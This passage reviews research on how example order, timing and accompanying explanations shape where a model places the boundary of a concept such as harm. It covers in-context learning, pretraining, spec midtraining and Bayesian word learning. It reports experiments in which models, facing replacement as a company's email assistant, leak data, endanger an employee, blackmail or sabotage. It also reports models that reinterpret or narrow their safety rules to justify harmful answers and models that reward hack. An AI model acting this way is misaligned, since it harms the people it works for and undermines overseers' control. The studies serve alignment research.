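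The same detail limits their finding that good orders don't transfer between datasets. For a single classification dataset, trying 16 to 32 orders on labelled development questions was enough to get within 2% of the best accuracy available. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set. The order they transferred was a shuffle of alphabetically sorted problems, which has little to do with the problems' content. An order based on content, such as clear cases before borderline ones, might still transfer.

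Gao and Gao found that shuffling their twelve examples moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. The shifts went in both directions and cancelled out, so the average margin did not change, which only appears to contradict the findings above. The average margin in their main model was 0.68 nats, which gives the right label a probability of about 66%, and losing one nat lowers that to 42%. A model can therefore have no general preference for early or late examples and still give a different answer when someone reorders the examples in a particular prompt.

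The neutrality comes from two opposing tendencies, neither of which gives the first example an advantage. The heads that look up stored labels favour recent ones, giving the last example roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the attention weight of the first, other things being equal. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against the most recent label. With the brakes switched off, the model favoured whichever label came last.

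Even when order effects cancel out on average, a developer who runs one prompt on a million messages uses only one order of examples, so any bias from that order affects every message. Averaging the answers over several orders would be safer but cost more.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of where a boundary lies. Suppose a test has 100 messages and the right boundary on the severity scale is 3.5, but one order of the seeds produces a boundary at 3 and another produces a boundary at 4. If five harmless messages lie between 3 and 3.5 and five harmful ones lie between 3.5 and 4, both prompts score 95%. They disagree about those ten messages, because the first prompt flags the five harmless ones and the second misses the five harmful ones. Choosing which error to accept is a moral decision. Li and colleagues measured only accuracy, so they would have recorded no effect of order here.

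*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) measured how many answers changed when a block of five examples, kept in the same order, was moved to different places in the prompt. On question-answering tasks, putting the block after the question changed more than 30% of answers without making them more accurate. On one news-sorting task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters changed up to 45.5% of its answers. Larger models were generally steadier, though not on arithmetic.

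Cobbina and Zhou describe a primacy bias because examples usually worked best near the start of the prompt. But they moved the whole block of examples relative to the instructions and the question, without changing the order within it. A count of changed answers also doesn't show which way the answers changed. To show that a boundary had moved towards the first seeds, a study would need to find that the model counted more mild cases as harm when mild seeds came first.

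### Similarity, rules and what has changed since 2022

On the severity scale, learners that compare cases with remembered examples drew the boundary in a different place from learners that summarize the examples, and learners that apply a rule can draw it somewhere else again. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) reported the finding mentioned earlier, that small transformers generalise by similarity from a prompt and by rule from training. They also tested language models pretrained on ordinary text, using colour and shape words with nonsense labels.

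The contrast was weaker there. A model with 70 billion parameters partly followed rules when it learned from a prompt, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with a billion relied almost purely on similarity. Networks trained from scratch on artificial data did not follow rules more as they got larger. Chan and colleagues suggested that natural language contains many rule-like patterns and that only large models pick them up.

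Newer work emphasizes training more and model size less. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts where copying the nearest example gives a different answer from applying the stated definitions. One prompt defines four word endings: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It includes the forms for one small thing, many small things and one big thing, and the model has to give the form for many big things called "wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the example of one big thing gives "wug-or-um".

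Of 17 models, eight clearly favored the answer that followed the definitions, six clearly favored the copied answer, and three were in between. Pythia-12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh of its size, applied the definitions. Chan and colleagues found their size trend in models of one kind, so the two results are compatible if training methods differ more between model families than within them.

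The change from copying to composing took a long time. In the training run that Yang and colleagues sampled most densely, it took 336 to 630 billion tokens for the requested meaning to influence the answer more than the nearest example did. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the missing form without a list of options only at about 3.6 trillion. In separate experiments, adding synthetic documents that contained definitions followed by prompts to use them made a difference, while adding text that only contained definitions did not.

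This matters for a value concept when a prompt contains both a written definition and seed examples. Suppose the definition says that harm includes distress, but the only labelled harms are the broken arm and the burn. A model that applies definitions would count the prank as harm, while one that copies might compare it with the nearest labelled case and decide it looks more like a harmless joke. The 17 models could divide differently on harm, because word endings are far more regular than moral judgements.

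A developer cannot count on training to turn examples into a rule. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared giving large pretrained models the same information in a prompt and through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt. The gap narrowed when the fine-tuning data also included conclusions that a model had drawn from information in its prompt. These tests did not measure category boundaries.

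### When safety data enter pretraining

To test directly whether the order of training examples matters, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same labelled harms and non-harms in opposite orders, then compare where the boundary of "harmful" falls in each. Researchers have mostly varied when they introduce a whole kind of data and measured how well the model performs afterwards.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying a value concept in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, starting with only text that had passed a safety filter. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added examples of refusals and harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers. For some models, they also added a special tag that marked text as harmful. A fourth group, labelled 100%, trained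 only on the filtered text throughout.

The best starting point depended on the test. SafeBeam, in the table, is a text generation method that drops continuations the model itself is likely to tag as harmful.

| Test | Starting point with the best result |
|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests, ordinary generation | 20% or 60% |
| The same after fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% |
| Resisting harmful requests, SafeBeam | 0% |
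| Resisting specially optimised attacks, SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |
| Answering harmless requests, ordinary generation | 0% or 20%, by a small amount |
| Separating safe from harmful text in the activations | 0% |

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the closest measure of where the models' boundary around harm falls. If early safety data had taught the models an overly broad concept of harm, the models that started at 0% should have refused more harmless requests. They refused slightly fewer with ordinary generation and somewhat more with SafeBeam, although with SafeBeam a larger share of their answers were helpful. But the harmless requests came from a general collection of instructions, and few are likely to be borderline, so a model could handle them all correctly and still misjudge pranks.

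Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful text using the model's activations. Earlier starts made the two kinds of text easier to separate, slightly without the tags and more clearly with them. Better separation doesn't necessarily move a boundary. On the severity scale, shifting the prototypes from 2 and 7.5 to 1 and 8.5 puts them further apart but leaves their midpoint at 4.75.

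Starting earlier also means training on more safety data. A model that starts at 0% of training sees 600 billion tokens of the mixture that includes safety data, compared with 480 billion for a 20% start and 240 billion for a 60% start. Sam and colleagues answer that more safety data did not always make a model safer, so quantity alone can't explain their main results. That answer works for resistance to harmful requests, but not for separability, where the earliest start did best and also supplied the most safety data.

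### Early data that get in the way

Early data can also affect what a model learns later. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias and measure it as a difference in loss, or error, on some target data:

Δ = loss after other data came first − loss after target data came first

Both models go through the same second phase, mostly on target data, before they are compared. In the first experiments, small image-recognition networks began with pictures that had random labels. Wide networks ended up almost as accurate as if they had started with correct labels. Narrow networks never fully recovered their accuracy, even though they had largely stopped giving the random labels by the end.

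This differs from the primacy effect in the star task, where the first photograph pulled the final drawing slightly towards itself. A boundary moved towards the first seeds would cause errors in a predictable direction, while a network with less room for new learning might make them in any direction.

The effect also appeared in language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion parameters. Models trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training ended with a higher loss on English than models that began with English. But the two groups also trained on different amounts of English, which could explain some of the gap. The second half was 75% English for both, so English made up 37.5% of all training for the first group and 87.5% for the second. Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was long enough for learning to mostly level off, which reduces this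 concern but doesn't remove it.

To address this, Harwani and Zheng replaced 30% of training updates, from the start, with batches from a sample of the English data that would otherwise come later. In the billion-parameter models, this lowered the loss on English and on all the data together. The equivalent for harm would be to include some insults and pranks from the beginning rather than saving them all until after the injuries. If a small model learned the late, mild cases poorly, its boundary for harm could end up too high, but they did not test anything like this.

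### Early data that protect later learning

A concept also has to last through later training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), models with 135 million and one billion parameters went through pretraining, then training on a target subject, and then fine-tuning on something unrelated. The targets were texts about music and instruction-following. In some runs, pretraining also included part of the target data.

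With the smaller model and music as the target, models with and without early exposure had nearly the same loss on music after the dedicated training. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with early exposure had forgotten less. A developer who tested only before the chemistry fine-tuning would have missed this benefit.

Feng and colleagues also controlled for quantity, so their evidence about timing is cleaner than the comparison of safety starting points. Every model saw each piece of music data once, either during pretraining or afterwards. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the immediate results worse but improved what the models retained, and they concluded that it was best to split the data between the two stages. They suggest that early exposure builds more specialised features, which later training disturbs less.

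Retention preserves a boundary whether or not it is in the right place. If early seed examples made a model's concept of harm too narrow, retention could make the mistake harder to correct. The early examples would then have a lasting practical effect, even though their timing would not have caused the mistake. Midtraining on a model spec raises the same issue, since it also comes before fine-tuning.

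### Traces of the training order

A model's activations may reflect the order in which it learned things even when its answers don't. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a billion-parameter Llama model in six stages, each on facts about a different group of famous people, whom they had given meaningless aliases. Afterwards, the average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A simple classifier could distinguish people in the first stage from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including people left out of the classifier's training data.

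Later training on shuffled data did not erase this trace. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who fine-tunes on severe harms, then mild ones, and finally a shuffled mixture should not assume that the mixture removes every sign of the original order.

The trace mostly reflects recency. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, so its first appearance no longer determined its place. Longer training on a group also pushed it towards the recent end. The model could learn to report an alias's training stage with about 80% accuracy, so it has access to that information and might use it to favour newer cases when a developer's labels conflict. These experiments couldn't show whether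 it does, because the facts about the six groups didn't contradict each other.

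## Deciding what to explain and what to show

The broken arm and the burn are ambiguous examples, which fit two or more concepts equally well. Both count as "harm" whether the word means bodily injury or anything that needs a doctor, so a learner can't work out which meaning is intended, whatever order the cases come in. Even after a thousand fractures and burns, the learner couldn't tell whether a bruise counts, since a bruise is an injury but doesn't need a doctor.

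For an ideal Bayesian learner, an ambiguous example multiplies the probabilities of both rules by the same amount, so the odds between them don't change. Which rule the learner favors then depends on what it believed beforehand. In the magic-egg experiments with ambiguous eggs, this depended partly on people's habit of adding or subtracting last. In a language model, it depends largely on pretraining.

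When several rules fit the seed examples equally well, a developer can distinguish between them by adding a contrast case, which differs from a seed example in one feature and gets the opposite label. The developer can instead leave the examples unchanged and explain the concept, so that one rule is more likely from the start.

### The same cheeses, two different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether explanation can do this. Their method adds a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learns from synthetic documents that discuss its spec. They demonstrated it with preferences about cheese:

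1. They wrote two specs that contained the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained the preferences by a liking for affordable, accessible things, and the other by a liking for things associated with American culture.
2. They produced a varied collection of documents about each spec.
3. They took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B that had been through pretraining only, and trained each copy on the documents for one spec.
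4. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed the cheese preferences and nothing more general.
5. They asked both models about subjects other than cheese.

The model with the affordability documents later preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the model with the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations were identical for both models, so they could not have caused this difference.

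The conversations still had an effect, since models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the two values less strongly. The conversations may have ruled out a third hypothesis, that the assistant has no such preferences, and so strengthened whichever value the documents had made more likely.

If harm works like cheese, two developers could fine-tune models on the same examples of broken arms and burns and get different boundaries. Suppose one model had first been trained on documents that explain harm as damage to the body, and the other on documents that explain it as suffering a person did not agree to. Both would classify every fine-tuning example the same way, but they would classify the towed-car prank differently.

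The cheese result is less dependable than it looks, however. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. To find out whether the documents really changed what the models learned from the conversations, they calculated

interaction = (documents and cheese − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

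where each term is how strongly a model showed the value in question. A positive result means that the documents had more effect when the cheese conversations followed. With two values and six models there were twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model had the largest interaction for America (0.16) and none for affordability. In three of the models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them.

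Models often learned a value directly from the documents, but the documents only sometimes changed how a model interpreted its examples. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

### Explaining why an AI should accept being replaced

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem. In the agentic misalignment test, a model works as a company's email assistant and discovers that it may soon be replaced. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

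The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no emails or tools, so they were very different from the test. The table gives the share of test runs in which the models acted harmfully.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor example conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations that included written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then those conversations | 5% | 7% |

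The middle row is the important comparison because it shows the effect of the examples alone. The documents made a large difference on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, the examples had already produced most of the effect, and the remaining gap may be smaller than the table shows. When Baines and colleagues retested the released Qwen3 models, they measured 14% without the documents and 11% with them.

The documents were most useful when examples were scarce. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to do equally well, and Qwen3 needed about 10 times less when the conversations included reasoning. With close to 80,000 conversations, Qwen3 reached almost zero without any documents. The smaller data requirement is encouraging for someone with only a few seed examples, although the smallest set in the experiment had 1,250 conversations and came after 41 million tokens of documents.

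### Reasons or more rules

An explanation can give the reason for a rule, or it can spell the rule out in more detail. Li and colleagues compared the two by writing three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and motivations behind each rule, and the third expanded the rules into many subrules. The second and third were about the same length, so length alone would not explain a difference in their effects.

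Adding either subrules or reasons to the rules reduced harmful behaviour in the agentic test. The two differed more in how much they reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. With the rules alone, this happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Subrules lowered these rates to 12% and 2%, and reasons lowered them to 2% and 0%.

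Models misuse policies by misplacing the boundaries of the concepts in them. A model that decides a prank can't be harm because nobody bled still accepts the rule against harm, but applies it to fewer cases. A list of subrules can prevent only the misreadings its writer thought of. Explaining the reason for the rule might also prevent others, if the reason implies something about them.

That condition may explain why a later experiment found almost no benefit from reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model with 20 billion parameters on three constitutions that had the same five rules, including a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. One constitution gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. The models learned these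 differences. When asked about its choices, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, while the one with the national reason cited benefits to America. But the three models differed little on tests of harmful behaviour and honesty.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests in the form of mathematics problems. All three learned to do so and justified it by narrowing the rule. Asked how to use stolen credit card details without getting caught, one model reasoned that there was no physical harm, and another that the request involved crime "but not violence". They had narrowed harm to bodily injury, a boundary that the examples of the broken arm and the burn might suggest.

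The national reason was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which doesn't help decide whether fraud counts as harm. Li and colleagues' spec explained the motivation behind each rule, and that kind of explanation is more likely to settle unclear cases. This difference is only one possible explanation for the studies' different results, since they also used different models, training methods and tests, and Khursheed and colleagues did only one training run per constitution.

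It is also hard to predict from a value's description what else a model will learn along with it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, fine-tuned four base models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each model's support for 66 values changed. For a value that a model supported in a share a of test cases before training and a larger share a′ afterwards, the score was

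(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap.

Similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one value changed the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the values was a better predictor (0.45, where the highest possible correlation was about 0.89). Without using activations, Liu and colleagues still made better predictions by comparing examples of responses that followed or violated the values than by comparing the descriptions. Training on two definitions of harm that read almost alike may therefore change different neighbouring concepts. A developer who wants to predict what else a reason will change should look at how the model applies it to cases.

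### When a few examples contradict the explanation

None of the examples in the cheese experiment contradicted the documents, but real training sets usually contain a few that do. Baines and colleagues invented a world to test what effect a few contradictions would have. In it, an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews in one of two ways. It can follow a Charter, which requires a crew to have enough skill, any necessary specialty and fewer than three voyages that week, and then favours crews that have had fewer voyages that year. Or it can maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

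Each copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, first received documents about clerks who follow the Charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text. It then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which following the Charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same crew. Other versions of this training set replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with assignments that fitted only one of the two motives. The table shows how often the models followed the Charter in new cases where the motives conflicted.

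| Documents before fine-tuning | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

With only ambiguous examples, the documents almost completely determined the result. But 164 contrary examples cut Charter-following from 90% to 13%, despite 190 million tokens of documents. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised Charter-following to only 17%.

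Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect of the documents is brittle, but an ideal learner would also switch to profit. The other 8,028 examples leave its odds unchanged, so the only evidence in the fine-tuning set about which motive is right comes from the 164 examples (2%) that favour profit. Suppose the documents leave a learner 90% sure of the Charter (odds of 9 to 1) and 1% of examples are mistakes. One example that fits only profit multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.99, which reduces the learner's confidence in the Charter to about 8% before it sees the other 163.

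Another of their tests is harder to explain this way. They trained models on a mixture in which 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured profit. If the models were choosing between the two motives, the opposing examples should cancel out and the documents should still determine which one they learn. Instead, the mixture removed most of the documents' effect. The models may have learned that either choice was acceptable, which is a reasonable conclusion from conflicting examples. Annotators who label pranks inconsistently could have the same effect on a concept of harm, even if their errors balance.

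The middle row of the table is the most useful for choosing what to explain and what to show. With no documents about either motive, 164 examples that favoured the Charter raised the model's Charter-following from 37% to 77%. The documents alone raised it to 90%. A small number of examples that fit only one rule therefore produced most of the increase that a very large body of explanation did.

The change barely showed in what the model said about the rules and its own preferences. Baines and colleagues asked the Charter-trained models multiple-choice questions about the rules, had them list the criteria for picking a crew, and gave them everyday dilemmas between fairness and saving money. The model with 164 contrary examples did about as well as the one with none and stated about the same preference for rules over profit. Yet its choices had reversed, and it had become more sensitive to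 cost, following the Charter less often as the Charter's crew became more expensive. Similarly, a model could define harm very well while what it counted as harm shifted with how inconvenient the concept was to apply.

The documents offer more protection when most of the examples support them. In a repeat of the agentic experiment on Qwen2.5, Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the good examples with responses that went against the spec. The other 98% still demonstrated the right behaviour, whereas the other examples in the trading world had been neutral. Harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31% in the model with the documents, and from 44% to 65% in the one without. With 20% contrary examples, harmful behaviour in the model with the documents reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

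### Rules that nobody demonstrated

A teacher might hope to explain a whole concept but give examples of only part of it. For harm, the teacher would explain that it includes injury, distress and loss of property, then give examples only of injury.

Baines and colleagues tested this with the seven Charter rules that can decide which crew gets a voyage. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples depended on only five. They left out the limit of three voyages a week and a tie-breaker based on how often a crew had deferred a voyage. The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without the documents. On cases that depended on the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model trained on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Explaining the two rules without demonstrating them improved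 the models' choices, but not enough to make them reliable.

Even these results partly reflect demonstrations, because about half the documents worked through particular cases. Explanations seem to work much better when they contain cases. In a separate experiment, Baines and colleagues used a smaller Gemma model and ambiguous fine-tuning examples. The usual documents raised Charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents that described the Charter only in general terms raised it to 37%.

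Fine-tuning can also weaken the parts of a concept that it leaves out. The same researchers invented a programming language called Python 4 and trained models on documents about its rules, such as writing AND and OR in capitals. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,024 examples that left out some of the rules, most of which demonstrated other Python 4 rules. On problems designed to test the omitted rules, the largest model used them about 75% of the time before fine-tuning and about 50% after. The smallest model fell from 48% to 9%. If harm behaves in the same way, a model trained on explanations of all three kinds of harm could become less likely to recognise distress after fine-tuning on examples of injuries.

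The kind of fine-tuning also matters. When Baines and colleagues replaced the example assignments with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous cases, without letting the model reason first, the Charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points. A version that could reason first sometimes quoted the Charter from memory and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

### Far from the documents

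OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that chose to behave well, and another trained on the same number of documents about fictional AIs that chose to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other questions.

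On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good behaviour ahead. In more varied conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When tested as agents, the three were indistinguishable on average. The copy trained on bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply have made alignment more prominent.

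Unlike the documents in the cheese experiment, these were stories and reports about AIs making choices. They gave reasons for the choices but did not explain a spec, and OpenAI lists knowledge of a spec among the things it had not yet tried. In the cheese experiment, the documents also helped a model interpret examples that came later. This experiment left out safety training, so no demonstrations of good behaviour followed the documents. The result is good evidence against relying on stories alone, but much weaker evidence against pairing an explanation with examples.

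Explanations may also fail when they conflict with what a model already associates with a concept. Models that learn to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in a test to get credit without doing the task, can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, presumably because pretraining has linked cheating with bad character. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it behaved worse in other situations than models that learned to hack without training on the documents.

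A second set of documents had the intended effect. It described models that hack as preferring to judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model didn't have. When the model later learned to hack, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add a new association but can't reliably override an old one. They tested only one model and one training environment, and reward hacking may be an unusual concept.

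A policy might count publishing someone's home address as harm even if nobody uses the address. This adds to the ordinary concept and probably conflicts with little that the model has learned. A policy that did not count insults as harm would have to override a familiar association between the two. The model might state this exception correctly but still treat insults as harmful when making decisions.

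### Showing the reason inside the example

An explanation can go into the demonstration itself as well as into separate documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from doing this. The Anthropic study used Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in 22% of runs across three tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

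The researchers first generated thousands of situations much like the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not take the harmful option. Training on these lowered the rate of harmful choices only to 15%, although every example showed the correct behaviour. They then generated responses with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about an AI's role and to work openly within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. These responses also avoided the harmful option, but they more often explained the ethical considerations. Training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%.

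The number of examples doesn't explain the gap, because the results were similar when every set had 8,000. But something other than the reasoning might explain it, because the extra instructions also encouraged honesty and deference to people, and the responses could therefore have differed in tone or in the alternatives they proposed. These examples contained no hidden thinking, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in the assistant's visible answer.

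Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations that looked less like the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. The rate of harmful behaviour was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

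Briefly mentioning a reason may achieve much less. Baines and colleagues tried adding phrases to their ambiguous trading examples, such as a sign-off saying that the clerk had made the assignment under the Charter. This had no strong effect. Reminding a trained model of the Charter by name during testing had no strong effect either, although giving it the full rules did help. The phrases only named the principle, while the advice conversations showed at length how it led to the choice.

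Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents taught Claude facts about its constitution better than conversations containing the same information, although the advantage was less clear on open-ended questions. In one experiment, a large set of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers recommend combining documents with examples that give reasons. The Gemini project, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, reports that fine-tuning on conversations instilled its chosen traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations.

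### Pairing a seed example with a reason

None of these experiments measured where the boundary of harm or consent falls, and all of them used far more text than the few seed examples a teacher would give. Their lessons for a short guideline or prompt are therefore inferences, but they are specific enough to act on.

The cheese experiment implies that a reason is useful only if it favours one of the rules the example leaves open. Four possible reasons for calling a burn harm show the difference:

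| Reason given with the burn | Is a painful bruise harm? | Is the towed-car prank harm? |
|---|---|---|
| "It was bad for her" | Probably | Unclear |
| "She needed medical treatment" | No | No |
| "It injured her body" | Yes | No |
| "It made her suffer in a way she had not agreed to" | Yes | Yes |

All four reasons apply to the burn. Before using any of them, a teacher can compare what each would imply about cases the learner hasn't seen. Results across six models were mixed, so the learner may not follow the reason even when its implications are clear.

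The comparison of specs suggests giving a reason for each rule and adding subrules where particular mistakes are likely. A general justification for the whole policy, such as protecting the company's reputation, would probably do little to show a model where the boundary falls. It resembles the appeal to American interests, which gave a model a motive to avoid harm but didn't help it recognise harm.

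The trading experiments imply that a teacher should check the other labelled cases before writing a better explanation. If the guideline says distress counts but a few labels treat distressing pranks as harmless, those may be the only examples that show how to treat distress. Correcting them is likely to help more than adding reasons. Each part of the concept also needs at least one demonstration. A reason that mentions distress should come with a case of distress, because with a second case of injury, only the explanation would cover distress.

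OpenAI's result is a reason to doubt that stories about good judgement can replace labelled cases, and to test the learner on situations that don't resemble the explanation. *Shallow Beliefs* suggests giving more examples where a policy departs from the ordinary meaning of a word, because a learner can repeat an unusual definition without applying it.

*Teaching Claude Why* supports giving the reason as part of the judgement. The example could say that the friend spent five minutes believing he had lost his car, that he had not agreed to this, and that ending the joke quickly reduced the harm without removing it, instead of just labelling the prank "harm" and leaving the principle to an introduction. A learner can then see which facts counted and that the quick ending did not change the answer.

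## Choosing the first cases

A teacher choosing the first examples of a concept decides how much they differ from one another, whether they lie near the middle of the concept or near its edge, and which cases with the opposite label to show alongside them. Each choice can move the learner's boundary, even if the teacher's own concept stays the same.

### How widely the examples differ

Three similar examples often make a learner less willing to extend a concept than one example does. Suppose a learner is considering two readings of "harm". The narrow reading covers 20 kinds of case, all physical injuries. The broad reading covers 100 kinds, which include the same 20 injuries as well as insults, threats, frauds and cruel pranks.

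If the teacher picks an example at random from everything the concept covers, the chance of picking any particular kind is one divided by the number of kinds. Independent picks multiply, so if all n examples fit a reading h,

P(examples | h) = (1 / size of h)^n

If any example falls outside a reading of the concept, the probability of the examples under that reading is zero. When the examples fit both a narrow and a broad reading, they favour the narrow one, and more strongly as examples are added. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the size principle. One injury has a probability of 1/20 under the narrow reading and 1/100 under the broad one, which favours the narrow reading by 5 to 1. Three injuries favour it by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1.

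| Injuries shown | Probability of the narrow reading, equal priors | The same if the broad reading starts out 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% |
| 2 | 96% | 71% |
| 3 | 99% | 93% |

An unsure learner can judge a new case by adding up the probabilities of all the readings that include it. Only the broad reading includes the towed-car prank, so with equal priors the learner puts the chance that the prank is harm at 17% after one example of an injury and below 1% after three. The last column matters for adults and pretrained language models, which have already learned that harm can include more than injuries. A strong prior for the broad reading delays the narrowing but doesn't prevent it.

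Replacing one of the three injuries with a public insult changes the result, because the narrow reading doesn't cover insults. The broad reading remains more likely even if the learner allows for mislabelled examples. Suppose 1% of examples are mislabelled, and these could be any of 200 kinds of case. The insult then favours the broad reading by about 199 to 1, and the two injuries favour the narrow one by about 25 to 1. Together they make the broad reading about 89% likely. But with four injuries and one insult, the narrow reading is again more likely, at about 76%, and the learner treats the insult as a mislabelled example. So a teacher who adds more injuries to a set with only one insult can cancel out the insult's effect.

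All of this assumes that the teacher drew the examples from the concept. Suppose instead that a moderator labels whatever messages arrive, and the first three happen to report physical injuries. The moderator would have labelled them "harm" under either reading, so the probability of each reading stays at 50%. An example that fits both readings is uninformative only if nobody picked it because it belonged to the concept. The examples in a written guideline are closer to random draws from the concept, because the author went looking for cases of harm, while those in a training set made from logged messages are closer to the ones the moderator receives.

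Independence also matters, because three injuries from one accident report amount to little more than one draw. A guideline's author rarely draws at random, since a broken arm comes to mind more easily than a night of worry and is easier to defend as an example. A learner who assumes random draws will then infer a narrower concept than the author intended. Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge that the size principle is only as rational as the assumption of random draws, and that a learner needs some way to drop that assumption.

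### Three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the principle on 22 students. The students saw one or three photographs labelled with an invented word such as "fep", and picked out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The table uses dogs as its example, but the figures are averages over all three categories.

| Examples of a "fep" | Other breeds of dog chosen | Other animals chosen |
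|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% |

After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", people applied the word to dogs of other breeds 76% of the time. After seeing three, they did so only 16% of the time, even though "fep" could still have meant "dog" or "animal". Three- and four-year-old children showed the same pattern. People generally extended the word to the smallest familiar category that contained all the examples, without being shown anything that was not a fep.

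Researchers dispute whether this comes from anything like the size principle. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, argued that three Dalmatians side by side are easy to compare, and that comparing them draws attention to shared details such as spots. They obtained the original result when they showed the photographs side by side. But when they showed the three photographs one at a time, for a second each, people chose 53% of the other dogs, compared with 31% after a single Dalmatian. Showing six examples one at a time didn't narrow the meaning either, although the size principle implies that six should be much stronger evidence than three.

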